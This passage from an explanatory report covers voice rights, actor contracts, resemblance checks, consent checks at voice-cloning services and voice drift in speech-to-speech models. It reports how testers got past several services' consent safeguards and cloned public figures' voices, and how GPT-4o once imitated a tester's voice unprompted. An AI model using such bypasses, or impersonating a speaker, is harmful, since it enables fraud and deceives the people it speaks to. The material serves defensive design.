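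On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by a procedure that skips a formal vote but lets any senator block it by objecting. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that he feared it might cover satire. NetChoice, a critic of the bill, had already warned that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid penalties. Blackburn answered that the bill targets scams and does not threaten free speech. American developers still have to work with rules that vary by state.

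China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, extends the protection of a person's portrait to their voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this protection to an AI voice made from a voice actress's recordings. A media company owned the copyright in the recordings and had let a software company use them. The court held that the copyright did not include permission to synthesise her voice, and it awarded her 250,000 yuan. Developers that buy archives of old recordings run the same risk, because the seller may own the recordings but have no right to license the speaker's voice for AI.

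In the European Union, a recording of an identifiable speaker is personal data. If the developer relies on the speaker's consent to process it, the speaker can later withdraw that consent. Stricter rules apply to biometric data that a company uses to identify a person. A developer that compares its voices with those of famous people should therefore take legal advice on the comparison.

### What an actor's contract should settle

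Both the Lovo dispute and the Beijing case concern recordings that actors made for one purpose and companies used for another. Since January 2025, California has refused to enforce some contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. A developer that casts nonunion actors, as OpenAI did in 2023, would be wise to pay for a lawyer to represent each actor.

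Actors also need to hear what they are agreeing to. According to the Post, Jang played the actors sample AI versions of their voices and gave them a chance to leave the project. Any developer could do this before an actor signs.

| Term | What the contract should settle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The products that may carry the voice, and whether outside companies may use it in advertising, politics or companion apps | Lehrman and Sage believed they were recording for research. |
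| Languages | The languages and accents the model may speak in the actor's voice, and whether the actor can reject a poor result | The model can speak languages that the actor does not know. |
| New models | Whether the developer may reuse the recordings, and which new abilities, such as singing, require fresh consent | OpenAI's actors recorded for a cascade and later did more work for GPT-4o. |
| Duration | An end date and terms for renewal | The NO FAKES Act would limit licences to ten years, according to Ground News. |
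| Withdrawal | Who may end the use, how quickly the voice disappears, and what happens to recordings and trained models | Deleting the recordings does not remove the voice from a model trained on them. |
| Pay | A recording fee, continuing payments, and compensation if the developer drops the voice | The actor may lose income because of somebody else's complaint. |
| Sale or bankruptcy | Whether a buyer or creditor may take over the voice | Lovo went bankrupt during its dispute with the actors. |

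Pay needs particular care because a company can keep using a synthetic voice without another recording session. Greene explains that broadcasters usually negotiate a price based on their name, their commercial value, where the voice will appear and for how long. They may receive an advance fee, royalties or repeat payments. OpenAI promised to pay actors for as long as it uses their voices, but that promise doesn't specify what an actress earns after OpenAI withdraws her voice.

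The developer also has to be able to honor the actor's right to withdraw. It may stop offering a voice within days but need months to replace a model trained on that voice. The contract could forbid further training on the voice as soon as the actor withdraws, set a short deadline for removing the voice from products, and set a later date for retiring the old model.

### How to work a resemblance check

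A speaker embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a neural network calculates from a recording of someone's voice. Engineers train the network so that two recordings of the same person produce similar lists. To compare two lists, *a* and *b*, the software commonly calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means more similar voices.

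Greene's experts compared Greene's voice with the NotebookLM voice and reported a score of 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. Their company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from one speaker, but the score is not the probability that Google used Greene's voice. The experts also compared the NotebookLM voice with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity, so it is less likely that any NPR voice would have matched. Comparing it with the voice of the actor Google says it hired would be more informative, because a close match would support Google's account.

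Suppose a developer compares a new voice with those of 1,000 famous people. It has set the threshold so that two different speakers match by chance in 0.1% of comparisons, the false match rate. The expected number of chance matches is:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one match is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A developer with five new voices should expect five chance matches and, on the same assumption, has a 99% probability of at least one. Rejecting every voice that matched would therefore reject many harmless ones.

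In practice the comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same new voice. A common type of voice may match several famous people while an unusual one matches nobody. The average can still be one match per voice, but the probability of at least one match is then likely to be below 63%. The false match rate also depends on who is in the test. Men's and women's voices are usually easy to tell apart, so the rate averaged over all pairs will be lower than the rate among, for example, American women in their thirties. The developer should measure the rate on speakers similar to the new voice.

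A stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 0.01%, would cut the probability of a chance match to about 10%. It would also miss more voices that the public would find similar. The software estimates whether two recordings come from the same speaker, whereas the developer needs to know whether listeners will think of the same person. For this reason a match should go to a blind listening panel:

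1. Prepare short clips of the new voice, speaking as it will in the product. Mix them with ordinary voices and one known soundalike.
2. Recruit listeners from the intended audience and tell them nothing about the match.
3. Ask whether each voice reminds them of anyone, before anybody mentions a name.
4. Play the new voice beside the famous one and several similar voices, and ask which, if any, belongs to the same person.
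5. Compare the answers with a limit set before the test.

Suppose 15 of 100 listeners independently name the same actress when they hear the new voice, while no ordinary voice gets the same name from more than one or two listeners. The developer should then recast the part or ask the actress for permission. If none of the 100 listeners names her, up to about 3% of the audience could still do so, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be many people for a product with millions of users, so a clean result lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

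The developer should keep the dated casting call, the audition recordings and the panel's answers. OpenAI could support its account of Sky because it had records from before Altman approached Johansson.

### Why software can miss a role or manner

Engineers train speaker embeddings to recognise a person across different sentences and moods, so the network learns to ignore much of what is said and how it is said, but listeners use both. Jang thought that Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, although she acknowledged that both voices were breathy and husky. People who had seen *Her* also heard a friendly, flirtatious AI assistant, the part Johansson had played. Hathaway and Russell often scored closer to Sky than Johansson did, but neither was known for such a role.

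NotebookLM raises the same difficulty with a style of broadcasting. One reviewer quoted by Greene heard the "flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", with "uhms" and "aahs". A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, thought it sounded like Greene himself. Many presenters share that style, and a developer may have good reasons to want it. But a developer that asks for a public-radio manner, casts an actor who has one and adds the familiar hesitations may unintentionally end up with a voice close to a particular presenter's.

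The casting team should ask which performers are already famous for the role the model will play, and add them to the comparison regardless of their embedding scores. For a romantic companion the list would include Johansson, and for a dry, butler-like assistant it would include Paul Bettany, who voiced Iron Man's computer. The panel should also hear the voice with its planned name, script and launch video, since any of these may remind listeners of someone the voice alone would not.

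## Controlling custom and cloned voices

A developer that offers only preset voices can choose each speaker and get their permission itself. If it lets customers order custom voices, the customers choose the speakers, and the developer has to find out whether people it has never met gave their permission. How strict it needs to be depends on how easily clones deceive listeners and how much harm they do.

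### Whether listeners can spot a clone

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether a clone sounds like the right person and whether it sounds human. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a service from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, using recordings of only two responses from each speaker.

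In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were artificial.

| Pair of clips | How often the median participant answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11% |

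The last row shows that participants were not simply answering "same" to everything. They could tell similar people apart but usually accepted the clone.

In the second experiment, another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of the participants did no better than guessing on the clones. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people did better with longer ones, so a real phone call may give a listener more evidence. But the participants knew that some voices were fake, which a person answering the phone doesn't know.

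Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less ability to tell the difference. In one of their experiments, 50 British listeners labelled 62% of real voices as human, and 58% of clones. The researchers summarised this with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer:

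d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of real voices that listeners called human, *F* is the share of clones that they called human, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A listener who cannot tell the two apart scores 0. Putting in the group's averages gives:

z(0.62) − z(0.58) ≈ 0.305 − 0.202 ≈ 0.10

When the researchers calculated d′ for each listener, the average was also 0.10, which was not significantly different from 0. In another experiment with 50 new listeners, the average was 0.13, which was significantly above 0 but still tiny.

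Two differences in method may explain why these listeners did worse than those in the American study. Lavan and colleagues gave the cloning service about four minutes of speech from each person. They also removed breaths, a possible clue, from all the recordings, including the human ones. Their result is closer to what a careful forger could achieve, while Barrington and colleagues tested quick, unedited clones. Neither team tested people who knew the speaker. A mother might notice that her son's phrasing is wrong, though she might be too frightened to.

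Listeners were much better at spotting voices that ElevenLabs had generated without copying anyone, judging only about 40% of them to be human. Preset voices may still be hard to spot, because developers such as OpenAI make theirs from actors' recordings. Presets offer protection mainly because the user cannot choose whom they sound like.

Training listeners may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying those voices. Both listening studies used cloning services from 2024 or earlier, and the technology has improved since.

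### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count complaints that mention AI. According to the trade site PPC Land, the FBI received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of more than $893 million. Reported losses from all internet crime were about $20.9 billion. The count covers AI of every kind, including chatbots that write romance scams and videos that show celebrities endorsing bad investments, so it does not measure voice cloning. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Distress scams, in which a criminal uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, or about 0.6%.

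That $5 million is probably too low. The FBI counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI, and a victim who never suspected a clone would not have mentioned it. Criminals also use cloned voices in other frauds, for example to back up a fake email from a company's chief executive. But some victims may blame AI when the caller was a human impostor.

People often cite a much larger figure in arguments about cloning. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, cited $3.5 billion in losses to impersonation scams in 2025, as reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. That figure includes every method of impersonation, and many of these scams need no AI. NBC Miami noted that scams in which callers pose as relatives predate the technology, and that there is little research on how often audio scams use AI. The official figures therefore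 show that cloned voices cause some losses, but not how large those losses are.

Figures for financial losses also leave out political harm. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire are estimated to have received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The man who made the recording used ElevenLabs, where cloning cost as little as $5 a month, and was paid $150. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the telephone company that carried the calls $1 million.

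### Who needs a custom voice

The case for custom voices is strongest for people who have lost their own. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described a small preview of Voice Engine, a model that reads text aloud in a person's voice from a single 15-second sample. Doctors at the health system Lifespan used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video the patient had recorded for a school project.

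Other partners used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice, to give non-verbal people a consistent voice across languages, and to read to children. A preset could serve some of these purposes, as well as many companies that want a distinctive brand voice, particularly now that OpenAI offers outside developers more presets. An AI developer can reasonably ask why none of its presets will do before agreeing to build a custom voice.

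OpenAI required the partners in its preview to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and to tell their audiences that the voices were AI-generated. It barred them from impersonating anyone without consent or a legal right, and from building tools that would let individual users create their own voices. It also monitored how partners used the model and added watermarks to trace the audio. For any wider release, it proposed a check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

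OpenAI now sells a product called Custom Voices to organisations. Only eligible customers can have it, and they must apply through OpenAI's account or sales staff (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-Live-1 in 2026. Neither announcement lists the eligibility criteria or specifies whether OpenAI uses the no-go list it proposed in 2024.

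Salama also reported that OpenAI's newer models reproduce the original sample more faithfully. A speaker who approved an approximate copy of their voice may feel differently about a closer one, so the developer should play them the new version before switching models.

### Consumer Reports' test of six services

Other companies let anyone with an account clone a voice. In March 2025, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports published an assessment of six such services, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami described the checks:

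| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | The customer ticks a box to confirm that the speaker agreed. | The service has no evidence beyond the customer's word. |
| Resemble AI | The customer must record audio live instead of uploading a file. | Testers got past it by playing a recording from a computer. |
| Descript | The speaker must record a specific consent statement. | This was somewhat effective, but a clone from another service might pass. |

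Four of the six services charged nothing for a custom clone. Lovo, which the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had sued, was one of the four services that relied on a tick box.

Consumer Reports' test was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* pointed out that it relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves and that some did not reply. According to Biometric Update, Consumer Reports credited Descript and Resemble AI with making non-consensual cloning harder and judged imperfect safeguards better than none. The finding about ElevenLabs is consistent with the method that Lavan and colleagues used. They cloned 40 people's voices from a public database of recordings, so those people were apparently not there to read anything aloud.

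A later test covers only one of the six services, Speechify. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared with law students at UCLA, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to act against the company. The testers opened accounts with only an email address and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. Speechify had by then added a script for the speaker to read, but the testers found that it did not check whether the speaker had read those words, and that a customer could skip the step by uploading a file. These are allegations from a group that wants regulators to intervene. If they are accurate, the added consent step did not make unauthorised cloning much harder.

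### Matching a spoken consent statement

A working consent check has to establish that the person in the sample is present and agrees. It can do so in four steps:

1. The customer uploads a sample of the voice.
2. The service displays a new, unpredictable sentence, and the speaker reads it aloud within a short time.
3. Speech recognition software confirms that the words are correct.
4. A second program compares the live voice with the sample, using speaker embeddings like those in a resemblance check.

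ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a check of this type called Voice CAPTCHA, which compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. If the script were predictable, an old recording would pass, as happened at Resemble AI. If the check didn't compare the spoken words with the script, any speech would pass, as the Consumer Federation of America alleges happens at Speechify. If it didn't compare the voices, customers could read the script themselves and clone somebody else's voice.

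A clone from another service is harder to stop because it can produce any sentence in the right voice. The developer can add software that checks for signs of synthetic speech, but NBC Miami noted that such software often has trouble detecting it. For valuable or well-known voices, an employee could watch the speaker read the statement on a video call.

The check also makes mistakes with honest customers. Suppose that 100,000 people try to create a voice in a month and 1,000 of them have no permission. The check stops 95% of those 1,000 but also wrongly rejects 2% of the others:

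- unauthorised attempts stopped: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- honest customers rejected: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

Only about a third of the people the service rejects are doing anything wrong, and 50 unauthorised clones still get through. The service therefore needs staff to handle appeals, and they need to know that impostors will appeal too.

Some honest customers can never pass a check that requires fluent speech. The Lifespan patient, for example, needed a clone because they had lost the ability to speak fluently. In such cases, a doctor or legal representative could confirm the patient's identity and wishes. The developer should write this exception in advance, because staff who must improvise one are more likely to turn away patients or believe a false story.

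A match proves only that the speaker said the words. Lehrman and Sage recorded their voices willingly, but Lehrman believed his recordings were for academic research, and Sage believed hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. The statement should therefore name the customer, the product and the purpose. "I agree that Hill Pharmacy may use an AI copy of my voice to answer its phones" is better evidence than "I consent to voice cloning".

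### Checking the customer and the purpose

An identity check establishes who is responsible for a clone. The service can ask for a payment card, an official document or a company's registration details. Gradient Flow reported that Consumer Reports recommended collecting card details and running bank-style "know your customer" checks. The checks are partly meant to deter fraud, since people are less likely to commit it from an account in their own name.

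Criminals can get around identity checks with stolen documents or by paying someone else to open the account. In the New Hampshire case, the person who made the recording made it for someone else. An identity check would have identified the maker but not the client or the plan, and it would not have shown whether Biden had agreed to the use of his voice. Identity checks also burden honest people, because the service must store their documents and keep them safe.

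OpenAI goes further by approving customers before they receive a custom voice. The developer can then examine whose voice the customer wants, what it will be used to say and who will hear it. The examples below are invented, but they show how the same technique can deserve different answers:

| Applicant | Evidence to request | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy chain that wants its spokesperson's voice on its phone line | The spokesperson's contract and a live consent statement | Approve for that phone line only. |
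| A patient who is about to lose the ability to speak | Live consent now, and a note of who may manage the voice later | Approve quickly, with no public access to the voice. |
| A media company with an archive of old interviews | Permission from each speaker, as well as the rights to the recordings | Refuse until the speakers agree. |
| A video company whose own clients will upload voices | A working consent check for every client | Approve only after testing that check. |

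The video company is the most difficult applicant because approving it means relying on its judgement about thousands of others. OpenAI avoided some of this problem in the Voice Engine preview by forbidding partners to let individual users create voices. That condition also excluded people who had a good reason to clone their own voices but no hospital or company to apply on their behalf.

Approval by application is slow, and a customer can change its plans after being approved. The process is practical for a developer with a few hundred business customers but would be hard for a service with millions of individual users. Such a service could approve low-risk uses automatically and send the rest to staff. For instance, a private voice for someone's own speech device carries less risk than one that can be used in thousands of phone calls.

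### Blocking well-known voices

ElevenLabs compares each uploaded sample with its "No Go Voices" list, which covers officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. It updates the list as new elections approach. OpenAI's proposed no-go list would work in much the same way.

The difficulty is that many ordinary people sound somewhat like someone famous. On the assumptions used for the resemblance check, a list of 1,000 voices and a false match rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 63% of honest customers. To reduce this to 1%, the developer would need a false match rate of only 0.001%:

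1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A threshold that strict will miss more samples that come from a listed person, especially if the recording is noisy or altered. The developer can reduce this trade-off by using a looser threshold and treating a match as a reason for closer checks instead of an automatic refusal. An honest customer could then prove that the voice is their own.

Blocks have failed in practice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that some of the most popular cloning tools had guardrails but still let users impersonate political leaders (Michigan Public, 2024). Two years later, the Consumer Federation of America's testers used Speechify to clone Biden's voice from a speech and reproduce the message of the New Hampshire call.

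Even a complete blocklist of famous voices would protect only the people on it, so it cannot replace a consent check for everyone. In a distress scam, for example, the victim may hear a clone of a grandchild's voice, which no such list would include. A blocklist is most useful as a second barrier for people whose voices could affect an election or a market, and whose recorded speeches give anyone an easy source of samples.

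### Contracts, monitoring and tracing

Contract terms give the developer grounds to act when a customer breaks its promises. For a custom voice, they should require the customer to keep proof of the speaker's consent, use the voice only in the approved product and stop using it if the speaker withdraws consent. They should also bind any other company the customer passes the voice to. A pharmacy chain will probably take these terms seriously because it has a reputation and assets to lose, but they won't deter a fraudster who signs up under a false name.

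Monitoring can catch some misuse by customers who passed the earlier checks. ElevenLabs uses automated systems to detect scams, hate speech and other prohibited content, and can block some of it before generating the audio. The Consumer Federation of America's testers gave Speechify several scripts from known scams, and it generated audio for all of them.

Even a good filter will have difficulty distinguishing a fraudster's request for bail money from one written by a scriptwriter or by a bank training its staff to recognise fraud. It also can't determine from the words whether the person whose voice is used consented. Patterns of use may be more revealing, such as a new account that clones many voices in a day or places hundreds of short calls to older people. With a full-duplex model, the developer has to monitor the conversation itself, because there is no finished script to check in advance.

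Tracing begins once somebody reports a suspicious recording. ElevenLabs designed its systems to trace audio back to the account that created it, and it offers a free tool that tests whether a clip came from its service. Watermarks can make this identification more reliable. But if the service never checked the customer's identity, tracing may lead only to an email address. It also comes too late for a victim who has already sent money to a scammer. Barrington and colleagues noted that detection software, too, mostly works after the event, not during a live call.

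### Restrictions when anyone can download a cloning model

Some developers release cloning models that people can download and run on their own computers. Resemble AI, one of the companies in Consumer Reports' test, released one called Chatterbox in 2025. The developer of a downloaded model cannot demand a consent statement, read the scripts or close the account. Critics of restrictions can therefore argue that strict checks mostly burden honest customers, because a determined criminal will use an open model instead.

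This argument is right about determined criminals with some technical skill, but many other offenders may lack the skill or the patience. The Consumer Federation of America observes in *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) that making convincing clones once required technical know-how, whereas a commercial service lets anyone make them immediately. The man who cloned Biden's voice, a magician and hypnotist, used a cheap commercial service. One case doesn't show what most offenders do, but it shows that convenience can matter even in a serious attack.

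A hosted service can also supply the computing power to generate many messages, and a hosted speech-to-speech model could hold many live conversations at once in a cloned voice. A skilled person could assemble a similar system from openly available parts, but that would take more work than opening an account. Hosted services are becoming more capable. Another Biometric Update article, citing The Register, reported that Microsoft's Azure AI Speech can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech and use it in more than 100 languages.

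The remaining argument is that a company that sells cloning bears responsibility because it can foresee how some customers will misuse it and profits from their accounts, whether or not others give a similar tool away. The Consumer Federation of America argues that companies like Speechify cannot rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because the service itself generates the speech. Consumers have also petitioned the FTC to hold cloning companies accountable, as Consumer Reports described in *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

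How much fraud these restrictions prevent depends on how many people give up when a service turns them away and how many switch to an open model. The FBI's published totals don't show this, because they group losses by type of fraud rather than by the tool the criminal used. Services could help by reporting how many cloning attempts they reject and how often investigators trace a scam to one of their accounts.

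The uncertainty favours restricting custom voices by default in speech-to-speech models. Most customers can use a preset, so the restriction affects them little, and a person who needs their own voice back can go through a supervised process. Some protection also has to come from outside the developer. OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, which would protect against clones from any source, including a model running on a criminal's own computer.

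## Keeping the model to its approved voice

A speech-to-speech model can change its voice without being asked to. This voice drift may cause the model to switch to the user's voice or another preset, or to shift gradually to a voice that belongs to nobody. A caller who hears their own voice answering may be frightened, and in a recording of the call they would seem to say things they never said.

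### Why a model can imitate its user

A speech-to-speech model generates sound much as a chatbot generates text. Software called a codec converts audio into tokens, numbers that each stand for a tiny piece of sound. The model predicts the next tokens, and the codec turns them back into audio. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes this cycle in Kyutai's model Moshi. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi takes in the user's audio, the text of its own reply and its own audio. It then predicts the next piece of text and eight audio tokens.

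The tokens have to capture how a speaker sounds as well as what they say, or the codec could not reproduce the voice. The user's voice is therefore part of the conversation the model is continuing. In recordings of real speech, a person who has just been talking often keeps talking, so the model may predict more of the same voice. A text chatbot makes a similar mistake when it writes the user's next line, but a speaking model may say that line in the user's voice.

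Developers also rely on this ability to give a model its approved voice. Nvidia's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that starts each conversation with a three-second recording and continues in the same voice. OpenAI put a sample of the preset voice in GPT-4o's system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. GPT-4o therefore has to copy the voice in the sample without copying the user's. As a call goes on, the user's audio gets longer while the sample stays the same length.

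A developer can reduce this risk by having a separate component produce the sound without using the caller's audio. GPT-4o lacks such a component, but VoiceChat, like a cascade, has one. VoiceChat's component works from the text of the reply and the three-second recording.

### What GPT-4o's testers heard

OpenAI released one example of the rare voice imitations it observed in 2024, but did not publish a count. According to The Decoder, the model shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice like the tester's. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* called the imitation a realistic clone, although the caption it quoted said only "similar sounding".

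OpenAI did not explain the episode. The news site Ars Technica suggested that background noise caused it, according to heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*. The recording is consistent with the model having begun to speak the user's side of the conversation, but a single clip can't establish the cause.

### Training on the approved voice

OpenAI's first safeguard was to train GPT-4o on ideal answers in the approved voice:

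1. The system message supplies a sample of a preset voice.
2. A user speaks, and the training example pairs this speech with an ideal answer in the preset voice.
3. Training adjusts the model to make that answer, including its sound, more likely.
4. OpenAI repeats this across all the audio examples it uses at this stage, so that the model learns to take its voice from the system message whoever is speaking.

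Kyutai trained Moshi on one consistent voice and, in *Moshi* (2024), tested whether the model kept to it. Its researchers generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, then used speaker embeddings to compare each stretch of Moshi's speech with an early sample of each speaker. Moshi's speech was closer to its own sample in 10,249 cases and closer to the other speaker's in 133, or 1.3%. The share did not rise as the conversations went on, and Kyutai concluded that training on one voice was enough to keep the voice consistent.

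That conclusion is too strong for a product. The 133 cases are more than one per hour of conversation, although some may be errors by the software rather than imitations a listener would notice. Kyutai also reported changes in the share only up to the 45th second, and many calls last longer.

A model seems to keep a voice more consistent when it has been trained on that voice than when it has only a sample. Nvidia measured how closely VoiceChat's speech component matched a given voice over four consecutive turns, with 1 being a perfect match. For voices used in training, the score barely changed, from 0.785 to 0.778. For new voices supplied only as a recording, it fell from 0.757 to 0.685. The test didn't involve the caller's audio, so a voice can drift even when the model isn't copying another speaker. A developer that makes custom voices from short samples should therefore test them over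 several turns, even if its preset voices have proved stable.

Adding a voice can also change the existing ones. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, trained an open speech model from Alibaba on one Chinese and one English speaker, with about 23 minutes of recordings from each. Two of the model's preset voices then changed to the new ones, because all the voices share the same weights. The new English voice was steady when Chen typed the questions. When Chen asked them aloud in English, the voice moved towards the Chinese speaker's, and its similarity to its answers to typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81.

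The model seemed to link each voice to a language more than to the chosen speaker. Chen recommends training on at least two speakers of each gender per language. The experiment used only 20 questions per language, but it gives developers a reason to retest every voice in every language, using spoken questions, after they add a new voice.

### Checking the voice during speech

OpenAI's second safeguard is an output voice classifier, a separate program that checks GPT-4o's speech as the model generates it:

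1. The user or the product selects a preset voice.
2. As GPT-4o produces audio, the classifier checks whether the speaker matches that preset.
3. If they match, the audio continues to the user.
4. If they don't, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

OpenAI did not publish how the classifier makes this comparison or how much audio it needs. Classifiers usually judge a voice more reliably from a longer stretch of speech. But if the classifier needs three seconds of audio, the system must either hold back the audio for that long or risk letting the user hear three seconds of the wrong voice. GPT-4o answers in about a third of a second on average, so a three-second delay would disrupt the conversation. If the model generates speech faster than it is played, the classifier can check some of the audio before the user hears it.

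OpenAI reported two measures of the classifier's performance:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The classifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning that it flagged every real deviation in the test. Its precision was 0.96, meaning that 4% of its flags were false alarms.

The test included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI wrote that the system caught 100% of "meaningful" deviations but did not define "meaningful". Many of the test clips probably contained a clearly different speaker, which is easier to catch than a slight change in the preset voice.

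### How many normal conversations it might stop

Precision depends on how many deviations the test contains, so it does not directly give the share of normal conversations that the classifier would stop. OpenAI did not publish the mix. Suppose that half the clips were deviations, for example 1,000 out of 2,000. With perfect recall, the classifier flags all 1,000. The number of false alarms is then:

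1,000 ÷ 0.96 − 1,000 ≈ 41.7

There are 1,000 normal clips, so the false alarm rate is about 4.2%.

Now suppose that people hold one million conversations and the voice drifts in 100 of them. If each conversation counts as one clip and the classifier performs as it did in the test, the results are:

- drifting conversations stopped: 100 × 1.0 = 100
- normal conversations stopped: 999,900 × 0.0417 ≈ 41,700

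Only about one in 418 of the stopped conversations would have had anything wrong with the voice. False alarms greatly outnumber real ones because drift is much rarer in this example than in the test, not because the classifier has become worse.

The answer changes considerably with the assumed mix:

| Deviations as a share of test clips | False alarm rate | Normal conversations stopped, per million |
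|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% | About 4,600 |
| 50% | 4.2% | About 41,700 |
| 90% | 37.5% | About 375,000 |

The last row is implausible for a usable product, which suggests that the test contained fewer deviations or that false alarms are rarer in use. The real figure is unknown, but OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations. It acknowledged that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. At a precision of 0.95 and an even mix, there would be about 52,600 false stops per million.

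Perfect recall also needs a sample size. If a classifier catches every deviation in a test of 300, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is because a program that misses 1% of deviations has roughly a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a miss:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A developer that wants to rule out a miss rate above 0.1% needs to test about 3,000 deviations without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to deviations like those in the test. The figure of 300 is an example, because OpenAI did not publish the size of its test.

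In the example where the voice drifts in 100 conversations, a 1% miss rate would let through about one imitation, while false alarms would cut off thousands of people. A brief imitation is disturbing, but so is being disconnected while asking about an overdose. A developer could respond to a first alarm by muting the model, restoring the preset sample and generating the answer again, then disconnect only if the voice is still wrong. The retry would add a pause, and the developer would have to test whether it reliably restores the approved voice.

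### Drift in longer conversations

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, ran 90 simulated English conversations with each of four open models, each conversation planned to last ten minutes. A language model wrote the user's lines in response to what the speech model had just said, and a synthetic voice spoke them. The researchers scored the speech model's later speech against its own voice in the first minute.

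They also tested two remedies on three of the models. The first was extra training that taught each model to behave throughout a long conversation as it does in a short one. The second combined this training with a compressed memory that keeps the last ten seconds in full and reduces each earlier second to a single token.

| Model | Similarity in the second minute | Similarity in minutes 8–10 | With extra training | With training and compressed memory |
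|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.337 | 0.531 | 0.617 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.520 | 0.768 | 0.802 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.749 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.560 (minutes 8–9) | Not tested | Not tested |

Moshi's last similarity score comes from only 11 conversations, because the researchers ended a session when the model repeatedly failed to answer. But the score had already fallen to 0.590 a minute earlier, when 43 conversations were still included. Kyutai's finding that Moshi's voice was stable for 45 seconds is therefore weak evidence that it would stay stable through a ten-minute call.

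Kim and colleagues did not compare the models' speech with the user's voice, so these scores do not measure how often the models imitated the user. Some of the decline also reflects a general breakdown. By the final minute, transcription software got almost every word of PersonaPlex's speech wrong, so the model may have been producing noises more than speaking as a different person. MiniCPM-o 4.5 kept its voice but often stopped responding.

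The remedies differed most in conversations of 20 minutes. With extra training alone, PersonaPlex's similarity fell to 0.158 in the last two minutes, compared with 0.579 when it also had the compressed memory. However, MiniCPM-o 4.5 originally recalled a fact from the start of a conversation more than 85% of the time, and did clearly worse with the compressed memory. A developer may have to choose between keeping the model's voice consistent and having it recall details such as a caller's allergy.

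Restarting the model every few minutes may be a simpler compromise. To make their training examples, Kim and colleagues generated long conversations in short segments and gave the model a written summary at the start of each. A product could do the same and supply the approved voice sample again each time, though the summary might omit something important.

### Choosing what to compare

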